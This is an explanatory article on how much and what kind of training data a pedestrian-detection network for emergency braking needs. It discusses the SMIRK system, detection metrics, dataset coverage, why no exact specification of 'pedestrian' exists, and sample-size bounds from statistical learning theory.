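# How Much Training Data a Safety-Relevant Perception Network Needs, and How to Choose It

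## What a perception network learns from data, and four meanings of "enough"

A perception network is a neural network that turns raw sensor readings, usually camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as where there are pedestrians, stop signs and free road. One familiar use is automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now have some form of emergency braking, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Automated vehicles depend on perception much more, because there may be no driver to step in.

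Engineers train a perception network to approximate a target function, the ideal mapping from sensor images to correct outputs. Nobody can write that function down exactly, so instead of giving the network rules for recognising people, they train it on images paired with the correct outputs. In situations these examples leave out, its outputs may be wrong, so the size and content of the training set affect safety. "How much data is enough?" can mean four different questions, and an answer to one can be useless for the others.

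### One camera image, from pixels to brakes

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK, a complete pedestrian emergency braking system, with its code, data and safety argument. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. It is still a good example because all its numbers are public.

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a country road. The car's radar registers an object ahead, and a small program calculates the time to collision. If this time falls below four seconds, the program passes the latest camera image to the detector. The image has 752 by 480 pixels with three colour values each, so the detector receives a little over a million numbers.

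The detector is YOLOv5s, a small open-source network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the layer before. At the end, the network divides the image into cells and predicts rectangles, called bounding boxes, around possible objects. Each box has a class (SMIRK has only one, "pedestrian") and a confidence between 0 and 1. A clean-up step then removes duplicate boxes around the same person.

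SMIRK then accepts a box as a pedestrian only if its confidence reaches 0.448, a cut-off Borg and colleagues chose to hold false detections to about one per thousand images. A lower cut-off would catch more pedestrians but also make the car brake more often for things that are not pedestrians. Next, a second network rejects images that look unlike the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

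### How training sets the weights

Before training, the network's weights are arbitrary, so the boxes it draws are too. Supervised training adjusts the weights using labelled examples, which are images paired with the correct boxes. In SMIRK, the simulator generates these boxes from the pedestrian's position. For real footage, people usually draw them, and they need a rule for who counts as a pedestrian. The rule varies between datasets. Some include riders, and the Caltech dataset labels a person walking in an enclosed sky corridor. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) cites this as an example of labelling that may add noise to training.

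The procedure compares the network's output with the label and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. For the confidence *p* of a box, SMIRK uses a standard loss called binary cross-entropy: −log *p* if a pedestrian is there and −log(1 − *p*) if not. A confidence of 0.9 in a real pedestrian costs 0.11, while a confidence of 0.1 costs 2.30. The next step is gradient descent. For each weight *w* the computer works out the slope of the loss *L*, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

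*w* (new) = *w* (old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. SMIRK's training used batches of eight images and ten passes through the training set, which comes to roughly 140,000 such corrections.

A network can have a low loss on its training images and still do badly on new ones, because it can fit peculiarities of the training images that occur nowhere else. Developers therefore keep three separate sets of data. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between models and settings (such as the 0.448 cut-off), and the test set to estimate the final model's generalisation error. This is the expected error on new inputs from a stated distribution.

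The performance estimate is reliable only if the test data are kept separate from the data used to develop the network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to lose that separation: putting nearly identical frames of one video in different sets, and repeatedly consulting the same test set while improving the model. SMIRK's developers kept the frames of each video together. They also divided the simulator's eight human figures among the sets, with three for training and validation, two for testing, and three, including the only child, for a final verification set used by engineers outside the development team.

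### Conditions, scenarios and the usual score

A braking system only has to work within its operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, light, traffic and speed conditions for which it is designed. SMIRK's ODD is very narrow: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, speeds of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

Engineers describe what happens within an ODD as scenarios, which are sequences of traffic scenes with the actions and events that connect them. In one scenario, for example, a woman starts 40 metres ahead and crosses from the left at 2 metres per second. Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenarios for each pedestrian figure by varying speed, angle, distance and direction. At ten frames a second, about 5,000 scenarios produced nearly half a million images. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the dataset is much less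 varied than the image count suggests.

Most detection results come as a mean average precision (mAP), a score that combines missed objects, false detections and errors of position. The calculation, which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets out, goes like this:

1. Compare each predicted box with the labelled one by intersection over union (IoU): the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width to one side gets exactly 0.5.
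2. Count a prediction as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5.
3. Compute precision, the share of predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found.
4. Repeat this while lowering the confidence cut-off. Recall rises and precision usually falls, which traces a curve. The area under the curve is the average precision for that class.
5. Take the mean over all classes.

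The result lies between 0 and 1. mAP@50 uses a threshold of 0.5, and the stricter mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

A detection that this score counts as false can still lead to the right driving decision. In one SMIRK image, the predicted box was too small, with an IoU of 0.3, so it counted as a false detection, although braking for that person would have been right. The score also treats distant and near pedestrians alike. For this reason, Volk and colleagues proposed a metric, reviewed in *EPSM* (2025), that accounts for velocity and object type.

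### Why a missed pedestrian differs from a misfiled photo

A photo app's labelling mistake is easily corrected, but a car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres every second, which leaves little time to correct a perception error. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports track tests of a 2024 Honda Accord with a pedestrian dummy. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the car began to brake about one second before it would have hit the dummy and stopped two to three metres short in all five runs. At night, with the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the car gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs.

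These were tests of whole products, so they cannot show whether missing training images, the sensors or some cautious setting caused the failure. Results for the other cars varied, and a Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run, day and night. But pedestrian braking systems generally perform worse in the dark. In IIHS research, they cut pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but made a negligible difference on dark roads (Carrier Management, 2025). About 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to AAA. In November 2026 the US regulator proposed giving large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its braking standard. The announcement, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites trouble at high speed and in low light.

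A photo app can also show every picture that might contain the right person, but an automatic brake can't safely react to everything that might be a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rated sudden braking for nothing as potentially fatal too, and as harder for the driver to counteract than a missed pedestrian, because a driver can still brake when the system misses someone but can hardly undo a full emergency stop.

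Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard losses give every example the same weight, so mistaking a person for road is penalized no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers who want training to reflect the severity of errors have to add weights for it or repeat the dangerous cases more often.

Averages also hide the dangerous cases. On SMIRK's internal test data, the detector found 99.86 percent of pedestrians and missed 191. Of those misses, 169 were among the 778 images in which the pedestrian was at the edge of the picture, entering or leaving the camera's view, so the detector missed more than one in five there. Some of those people were walking harmlessly out of view, but others were stepping into it.

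### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether a training set is big enough may want to know any of these:

1. Does the network reach a target score on average?
2. Do the data contain all the conditions that matter?
3. Would more data still change the result?
4. Is there enough evidence that the system is safe?

A target score is the easiest meaning of "enough" to work with. The developer picks a number, such as an mAP of 0.5, trains the network on growing amounts of data, and stops when the test score reaches it. The amount of data needed depends heavily on what is in the test set.

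The question about conditions concerns coverage, which is the share of defined conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a dataset contains. A million images of sunny streets provide no more coverage than a thousand. Gaps in coverage are common. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, note that existing models for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross have learned largely from daytime footage. A gap does not always hurt performance. SMIRK's training images contained no children, yet the complete system recognised 99.4 percent of the children within 80 metres in the verification data. Its developers could only know this because they had included children in that data.

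Stability concerns whether more data would change the result. If a team adds another batch of training images and the network's outputs barely change, more images from the same source will do little to improve that network. A network trained only on daylight images could become stable in this way and still perform poorly at night.

Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, give an example of a dataset that does well on one question and badly on another. They fine-tuned one detector on 5,000 clear-weather daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and another on the same images plus 5,000 taken at night. The test set had 1,000 day images and 100 night images.

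| mAP@50 on | Trained on day only | Trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly daytime test set | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| Real day images | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Real night images | 0.354 | 0.411 |

A team with a target of 0.46 on the mostly daytime set would have accepted the day-only data and even slightly preferred it, though that gap of 0.005 could easily be chance. The gap at night is more than ten times as large and favors the second detector. That detector had twice as many images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But quantity alone is an unlikely explanation, because the extra images brought no gain by day.

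Evidence of safety has to come from test data. Training images improve the network, but no number of them measures how often it fails. People often confuse training data with evidence of safety, either by citing the size of a training set as proof or by moving hard test images into the training set. Moving those images may well help the network, but it leaves nothing independent to check it on. SMIRK's verification set held 208,884 images, nearly twice as many as its training set, but they covered only three simulated figures on one kind of road at midday.

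### Why a bare number means little

SMIRK was trained on roughly 110,000 images, and Hashemi and colleagues' day-only detector on 5,000. Yet SMIRK's task was much simpler, with one class, one kind of road and one pedestrian at a time. Part of the explanation is that SMIRK's frames were near-copies of each other. Another part is that Hashemi and colleagues started with a network pretrained on other images and only adjusted its weights, whereas SMIRK's developers trained theirs from scratch. The architectures also differed, since SMIRK used YOLOv5s and Hashemi and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a larger design. These two figures are therefore not enough to estimate how many images a third system needs.

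The sensor matters as much. Hashemi and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with wildlife cameras, most of which switch from colour to greyscale infrared after dark. The day-only driving detector lost about a third of its score when moved from day to night, while the wildlife classifier, also trained only on day images, lost about nine tenths. The tasks and scores differ, so the two losses are only roughly comparable, but omitting night images clearly leaves a different-sized gap in the training data for each camera. A figure such as "100,000 images" therefore holds only for a stated sensor, network, set of starting weights and task.

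## Why no exact specification of the target function exists

An exact specification defines which outputs are correct for every possible input. Engineers can come close to writing one for an antilock brake because they understand the physics of a slipping wheel, but they have nothing comparable for finding pedestrians in a camera image. The lack of a specification to check the trained network against is part of why "enough data" is so hard to define.

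Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, write a specification as a pair of conditions. A precondition picks out the legal inputs, and a postcondition limits what the function *F* may return for them:

for every image *I*: if *I* satisfies the precondition, then the pair (*I*, *F*(*I*)) satisfies the postcondition

A specification is complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal image, and partial if it allows several for some images. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, recommends many methods for verifying and testing software. Salay and Czarnecki estimated that about half of them are unusable without a specification.

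The case against an exact specification for pedestrian detection has four premises:

1. A specification must settle the correct output for every input.
2. The inputs are pixel arrays, and there are far too many to list, so the specification has to be a rule.
3. "Pedestrian" is a human concept that nobody has defined in terms of pixels.
4. Human judgement is the only reference, and it is vague and inconsistent at the edges.

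The opening premise only repeats the definition. The others need checking.

### Too many images to list

Take a small greyscale camera with 100 by 100 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel. The number of distinct images it can produce is

256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁸²

Each image from SMIRK's colour camera consists of 1,082,880 numbers, so there are about 10 to the power of 2.6 million possible images. For comparison, the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all of these images look like static and will never occur on a road, but there are still far too many that could occur to label one by one.

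There are too many possible images to list the correct answer for each one, but a formula could still specify the function. For example, the rule "answer yes if the average brightness is above 128" gives an answer for every one of those 10²⁴⁰⁸² images.

Engineers can describe the operational design domain only in limited detail. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a single intersection. Engineers can list its lanes, signs, weather and road users, but the possible combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite. The written description therefore stays coarse, and the finer detail has to come from recordings made under varied real conditions.

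### No definition in pixels

Salay and Czarnecki tried to write a partial definition of a pedestrian. Their sufficient condition is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. This condition is not necessary, since it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person who has lost an arm and a person whose head is hidden. Their necessary condition is being less than eight feet tall, which excludes lamp posts but not dogs or dustbins. They say that both conditions hold only with high likelihood. A mannequin can meet the sufficient condition without being a pedestrian, and a street performer on stilts can be a pedestrian taller than eight feet.

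A worse problem is that "leg" and "torso" have no definition in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A logician can write the condition in symbols, with a predicate for each body part, but a computer can't check it against an image until someone defines a leg. Describing the body as a jointed wire frame that software can fit to an image partly solves this, but part of that model still comes from training examples.

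*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". It cites evidence that rules only partly capture categories such as pedestrians, and that examples have to supply the rest. If that is right, training on examples will remain necessary because no one will be able to write a complete definition. Seshia, who works on formal verification, raises the same problem for vehicles: "How do you specify 'a car'?"

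### Six hard cases

The rule's condition about standing on two legs excludes a person in a wheelchair, although nobody doubts that the car should brake. Someone dressed as a bear for a carnival is a similar case. Everyone who knows there is a person inside agrees that the car should brake, but an annotator who sees only one blurry frame might mistake the bear for an inflatable.

Another problem is that an image may not contain enough information to determine the correct output. From the right spot, a life-size poster of a woman on the side of a bus shelter can produce the same pixels as a woman standing there. The correct output is "pedestrian" for the woman and "nobody" for the poster, so no function of that single image can be right in both cases, however precisely "pedestrian" is defined.

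Other sensors help, since a laser scanner would register the poster as flat, but each sensor can be fooled in its own way. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the dummy cars that developers use on test tracks, which look like ordinary cars to the sensor but do no damage in a collision.

A reflection in a shop window shows a real person who is somewhere else. The correct output depends on whether the label means "a person is visible" or "a person is at this location", and an emergency brake needs the person's location.

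When one leg shows behind a parked van, everyone infers a person, but people can disagree about whether the bounding box should enclose only the leg or the whole body as far as one can guess it. A detector trained on one convention can find the person and still fail a test labelled by the other, because its box may not meet the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

People can only guess whether a figure three pixels tall is a person. In a simple camera model, an object's height in pixels is *f* · *H* / *Z*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *H* the real height and *Z* the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall who fills three pixels is about 570 metres away. Emergency braking does not require a firm answer at that distance.

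Human judgement is unreliable in borderline cases, but that explains only some of the hard cases. People agree about the wheelchair case, but the written rule fails. In the poster case, even a perfect judge could not determine the answer from the pixels.

### Datasets with different pedestrians

The teams that publish driving datasets have had to choose their own rules for such cases, and they have chosen different ones. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) reports conflicting lists of classes with inconsistent definitions. Driving datasets for object detection distinguish at most 23 classes, while those for segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, distinguish between 24 and 66. Datasets also differ in how they label riders, so two detectors can each match the labels of their own dataset perfectly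 and still disagree about the same cyclist.

Definitions also become outdated. Abrecht and colleagues note that many datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The rider moves several times faster than someone walking, which matters a good deal for software that predicts the rider's position two seconds ahead.

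Conflicting class lists show that the people who write labelling rules disagree with each other. Annotators can also disagree when they apply the same rule to the same image, and measuring how often they do takes several independent labels per image. The measured rate would depend heavily on how many hard cases the sample contains. Abrecht and colleagues do not report a rate, but they call perfect labelling an elusive goal, partly because the people who write the rules may not word them as they intended.

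### Where the chain from goal to software breaks

Carmakers develop safety software by refinement. They turn a safety goal into a system requirement, then a software requirement, then code, and at each step someone checks that the new version still satisfies the previous one. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that every step relies on some model of the world. In an airbag's model, an accident is an acceleration above a certain threshold. This model is complete because it gives an answer for every reading, but it is too simple. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash and set off the airbag. The implementation met its specification, so even a complete specification does not guarantee the intended behaviour.

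Engineers have no complete model of object recognition, not even a crude one. They assume that each input has a correct class, but they know that class only for a sample of inputs. Spanfelner and colleagues call such incomplete models underspecified and say that the samples serve as a partial specification. Tests can show that the code runs as written, that each artificial neuron computes its sum correctly, and that the network reproduces the samples, but these results don't establish that the brake will activate for the right objects.

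Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe the problem more broadly as a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do, which they often leave unstated, and the explicit specification engineers use to build it. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to the system taking over decisions that used to depend on a driver's interpretation and ethical judgement.

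Machine learning does not close this gap, according to Burton and colleagues. Although engineers no longer have to write the specification, they now have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns an object an 83 percent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the network assigns 26 percent to a human and 67 percent to a road sign.

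Their suggestions for narrowing the gap include limiting the system to mapped areas or certain stretches of highway, adding independent sensors, and checking outputs for plausibility. Restricting the operating area makes the specification easier to write but limits what the vehicle can do. SMIRK, which is limited to one pedestrian on an empty rural road, is an extreme case of this trade-off.

### What engineers can specify

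Engineers can still state a good deal about pedestrian detection exactly, and the most useful example is braking distance. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 19.4 metres per second. With a deceleration *a* of 8 metres per second squared, it needs *v*²/2*a*, or about 24 metres, to stop, and a half-second delay before braking adds another 10. A developer can therefore require the system to detect every pedestrian in the car's path before the distance falls to 34 metres, and can accept any output for figures half a kilometre away. These requirements specify the distances at which the detector must be right, but they don't define what counts as a pedestrian.

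Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build a safety argument from requirements like this. They treat the perception task as a function *T* from images to correct outputs and the network as another function *C*. A misperception is any image *x* for which *C*(*x*) differs from *T*(*x*), and only some misperceptions are hazardous. Missing a vehicle 20 metres ahead may cause a crash, while missing one far away may not matter. They also cite other researchers who started from the rule that a car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derived the requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. This work makes the demands on the network far more precise. But *T* only names the target function without specifying it, and the definition of a misperception assumes that someone can say what *T*(*x*) is.

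Simple geometric checks can run while the car is driving. With the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, an eight-foot person 20 metres away is 122 pixels tall in the image. If the detector draws a 300-pixel-high box around an object that the radar measures at that distance, the object would have to be six metres tall, so a hand-written rule can reject the detection.

Spanfelner and colleagues consider a system that brakes only when a collision with another vehicle has become unavoidable. They say that physical constraints alone would let the system detect this only several hundred milliseconds before impact. At 40 km/h, a car travels 3.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and braking hard over that distance would cut the impact speed only to about 30 km/h. To brake earlier, the system needs assumptions about reaction times, tyres and what other road users will do, and any of these can be false.

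Another option is to choose a requirement that is easier to specify. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which they consider impossible to specify completely, with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which they think engineers could specify and program without machine learning. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the broader requirement covers the narrower one. However, detecting obstacles is not enough when the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is the person. The broader requirement also makes false alarms more likely. Spanfelner and colleagues mention drink cans and gully covers that a radar might mistake for cars.

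Salay and Czarnecki also propose invariances, which require that a given change *g* to an image *I* must not change the output, so that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). Examples of *g* are changes in snow, season or lighting, and shifting the whole image one pixel to the right. Such rules cover an unlimited number of images, and developers can build them into a network's design or its training loss.

However, an invariance leads to absurd results if it is taken literally. If a SMIRK image is shifted to the right 752 times, the pedestrian is no longer in the picture, but the correct answer under the rule is still "pedestrian". If an image is darkened one brightness level at a time, it eventually becomes black. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, in which no single grain makes the difference between a heap and no heap. An invariance therefore needs a limit, which someone has to choose.

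### Limits measured on people

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set out to measure that limit. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect a network's.

About 2,000 people took part through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant had to choose "car" or "not car". The researchers degraded images in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and degraded images for each. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same image.

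To compare frost with blur, Hu and colleagues measured both on a common scale, 1 − VIF. VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the picture, count as zero. The researchers then sorted people's answers by the size of the change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those for the originals up to 0.91.

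They then tested 13 pretrained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some accuracy losses were small. Under frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, fell only from 99.57 to 99.07 percent. The test was also very strict. To pass, a network's loss plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less. Under noise, ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, a spread so large that even a perfect score on the noisy images would have failed. Other losses were too large to be explained by the strictness of the test. One network trained on small, low-resolution pictures dropped from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed.

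The experiment turns a vague boundary into a number that software can check. Hu and colleagues put the viewing time at 1,000 seconds per type of degradation, compared with about 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. But the number holds only for one task and one kind of image. Both frost limits fell to 0.61 on the low-resolution pictures. Seeing an image for a fifth of a second is also unlike driving, where a person watches a scene develop, and recognising cars may differ from recognising pedestrians.

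The larger limitation is that the requirement compares a network with itself. In an example from the paper, ResNet50 classifies one image in three correctly both before and after a change in brightness, so it meets the accuracy requirement. A human label is still needed to determine whether the network classified the clean image correctly.

### Classes taken from traffic law

Traffic law offers a way to decide which classes a network must tell apart. Mori and colleagues listed what the German road traffic regulations require a car to do about each kind of object. At a pedestrian crossing, for instance, a car must let pedestrians cross. Objects belong to the same category if and only if the car has the same duties toward them.

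This gave 39 legal categories. Mori and colleagues added six more for collision safety, partly by separating people with little protection, such as pedestrians and cyclists, from other road users. They then added everyday classes to make labelling easier, because the law alone gives no reason to distinguish a tree from a wall. The categories in existing datasets matched the result only to a limited degree.

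The method gives a reason for each distinction, whereas dataset designers have mostly relied on their own judgement. It does not specify which images show a pedestrian, because legislators write for readers who can already recognise one. Mori and colleagues also used only one country's rules, and they say the usefulness of their categories for driving still needs validation.

### Whether the dataset is the specification

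Some engineers say the dataset itself is the specification. In the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021), Bosch engineer Lydia Gauerhof writes that training data "encodes the desired functionality". *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) similarly describes training data as standing in for specific requirements. This view is partly right, because the labels define the correct output for their own images, and a few labelled examples often explain a class better than a paragraph of rules.

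They settle nothing else, however. Suppose a team labels a million distinct images from the 100 by 100 camera with "yes" or "no". A function that agrees with every label is still free to give either answer on each remaining image. With *N* = 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, the number of such functions is

2 to the power of (*N* − 1,000,000)

If the output is a confidence between 0 and 1, infinitely many functions fit the million training images. Some of these functions find every pedestrian on earth, and others find only those in the images. The network's design and the training procedure determine which one the network learns, so several trained networks can fit the same data and differ on other images. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with measurements that fit a straight line well although they come from a sine wave.

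A dataset also can't show what it omits. If it contains no wheelchair users, the design domain may exclude them or none may have passed the camera, and the images look the same either way. To notice the gap, someone needs a list that comes from outside the data. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) drew up such a list from attributes that commonly accompany the concept "pedestrian", including wheelchair use, to guide which images to add.

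Gauerhof describes how a team without such an outside standard finds that its detector mistakes trees for pedestrians, adds more trees to the data and retrains. It then finds another wrong pattern, fixes that, and so on. To stop, the team has to say what behaviour is acceptable, which depends on the rest of the vehicle. For example, a later component that tracks objects over time might catch some of the detector's mistakes.

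Treating the data as the whole specification would also make verification circular, because a network that reproduced all its training labels would be correct by definition, whatever it did on the road. The dataset is better understood as a partial specification that specifies the correct output only for its own images.

### Cannot, has not, or too costly

Pedestrian detection has no exact specification in Salay and Czarnecki's sense, which requires that a person can grasp the specification's limits. The reasons for this differ from case to case. An exact rule in pixels is easy to produce, because a trained network assigns a definite output to every possible image, but people can't read the network and see whether it matches what they meant.

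Part of the target function cannot be specified at all. No rule based on a single image can distinguish a real woman at a bus shelter from a photograph that produces the same pixels, so telling them apart would require more information than the image contains.

Other parts of the target function could be specified but have not been. A committee could quickly settle by convention whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian and whether a bounding box includes the hidden part of a body. The safety standard ISO 21448 covers such omissions. It counts "insufficiency of specification" among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. A somewhat arbitrary rule can make even a vague boundary exact, as the law does when it sets an age of adulthood.

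Much of the rest would take too much work to specify, because the specification would have to cover every posture, garment and partial view, in every light. AI may reduce that work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them, and generate cases in which two candidates differ. For pedestrian detection, such a case might be an image of a child half hidden by a pram, which only one candidate counts as a pedestrian. Someone would still have to look at the image and decide which candidate is right.

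## What statistical theory says about the number of examples

Statistical learning theory studies when a network that does well on its training images will also do well on new ones, and its formulas include the number of training examples. For image networks, the simplest formula requires trillions of images. Refined formulas require far fewer, but the tightest ones rely on testing the network on images it has not trained on.

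### Three reasons a network misses its target

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the gap between a trained network and the target function into three parts. Write *E*(*f*) for the expected loss of a function *f* on new inputs. Let *t* be the target function, *b* the best function the network can compute with any setting of its weights, *s* the function with the lowest average loss on the training sample, and *r* the result that training delivers. Then

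*E*(*r*) − *E*(*t*) = [*E*(*b*) − *E*(*t*)] + [*E*(*s*) − *E*(*b*)] + [*E*(*r*) − *E*(*s*)]

The brackets are, in order, the approximation error (the network cannot express the target), the estimation error (the sample is too small to identify the best function) and the optimisation error (training stopped short of the best weights for the sample). The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this split.

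More data reduces the estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet say this error usually shrinks at a rate between 1/√*n* and 1/*n* for *n* examples, so halving it takes two to four times as many examples. More data does not change the approximation error. If a network is too small to tell a child from a bollard, another million images of children will not help. The optimisation error can even grow, because each pass through a larger dataset takes longer and a fixed computing budget then allows fewer passes. None of these three errors covers cases like the bus-shelter poster, where the image itself does not settle the answer.

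### What universal approximation promises

Universal approximation theorems concern the approximation error. Hornik's classic 1991 theorem shows that a two-layer network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. So some network, with suitable weights, can detect pedestrians about as well as any continuous function can.

The theorem gives no procedure for finding those weights and no number of examples. Later versions do give a network size. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, cite Yarotsky's result that about (1/ε) to the power *d*/*k* weights are enough to approximate a function of *d* inputs with *k* continuous derivatives to within an error of ε. A SMIRK image contains about a million numbers, so with *k* = 1 and ε = 0.1 the network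 would have about ten to the power of a million weights.

A drawback of expressive networks is that they can memorise their training labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* inputs in *d* dimensions. For SMIRK's roughly 110,000 training images, this comes to 1.3 million weights. SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million, so it may be able to memorise all its training labels.

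### The simplest sample bound

Suppose the network can compute only *H* different functions, and each output is either right or wrong. How many training images are needed for the training error to be a reliable estimate of the true error?

1. Fix one function before looking at any data. Its error rate on *n* independent images is an average of zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²).
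2. Training picks its function after seeing the data, and it might pick one that the sample flatters. To be safe, demand that the average be accurate for all *H* functions at once. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 2*H*·exp(−2*n*ε²).
3. Require this to be at most δ and solve for *n*:

*n* ≥ ln(2*H*/δ) / (2ε²)

A network with 25 million weights of 32 bits each has 800 million bits in total, so *H* is at most 2 to the power of 800 million, and ln *H* is about 555 million. With ε = 0.01 (one percentage point), the bound requires 555 million divided by 0.0002, or about 2.8 trillion images. The choice of δ hardly matters, since reducing the risk of failure from 5 percent to one in a million adds only about 54,000 images.

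ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25.6 million weights, and engineers routinely train it on ImageNet, which has roughly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The formula requires about two million times as many photographs. Solving it for ε with 1.3 million examples guarantees only that the true error exceeds the training error by no more than 1,460 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100 percent.

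For a single function chosen in advance, *H* is 1, and the same formula requires only 18,444 images at δ = 0.05. This case applies when a finished network is tested on a fresh test set. Nearly all of the 2.8 trillion images are needed because the function is chosen using the training data.

### Why the bound is so loose

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may be enough. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this point about the classical trade-off between approximation and complexity, which suggests that learning should be impossible for some architectures in use but does not prove it.

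Some of the slack arises because *H* counts the same function many times, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. *H* also counts many functions that training would never reach, and treats them the same as a sensible pedestrian detector.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that better counting would not fix the main problem. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, replaced every label with a random one, and trained as usual. A small version of the Inception network got 100 percent of the random training labels right and 9.78 percent of the test labels, about the rate expected from guessing. Trained the same way on the true labels, it again got 100 percent of the training labels right, and 85.75 percent of the test labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20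 percent of the random labels.

Any bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of images must hold for both runs. The gap between training and test is 90 points in the random run, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the true labels too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, on the classical account, a network that generalises well should be too simple to fit random labels, so its training error in the random run should have been high. A useful bound for these networks therefore has to depend on the data, or on the particular function that training found.

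### What the alternatives offer

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count of functions with the largest number of inputs for which the network can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. A straight line can separate three points in a plane in every way but never four, so its VC dimension is 3. The method works even for infinitely many functions, and the number of examples required grows in proportion to the dimension. Bartlett and colleagues found that for networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged) the largest VC dimension is of the order of *W*·*L*·log *W*, with *W* weights and *L* layers. For a ReLU network with the 7.5 million weights and 191 layers of SMIRK's detector, *W*·*L* alone is 1.4 billion. This is more than the 240 million bits in the weights, because the theory assumes that every weight has unlimited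 precision. The VC dimension is also the same for real and random labels, so it too cannot account for the results of the random-label experiment.

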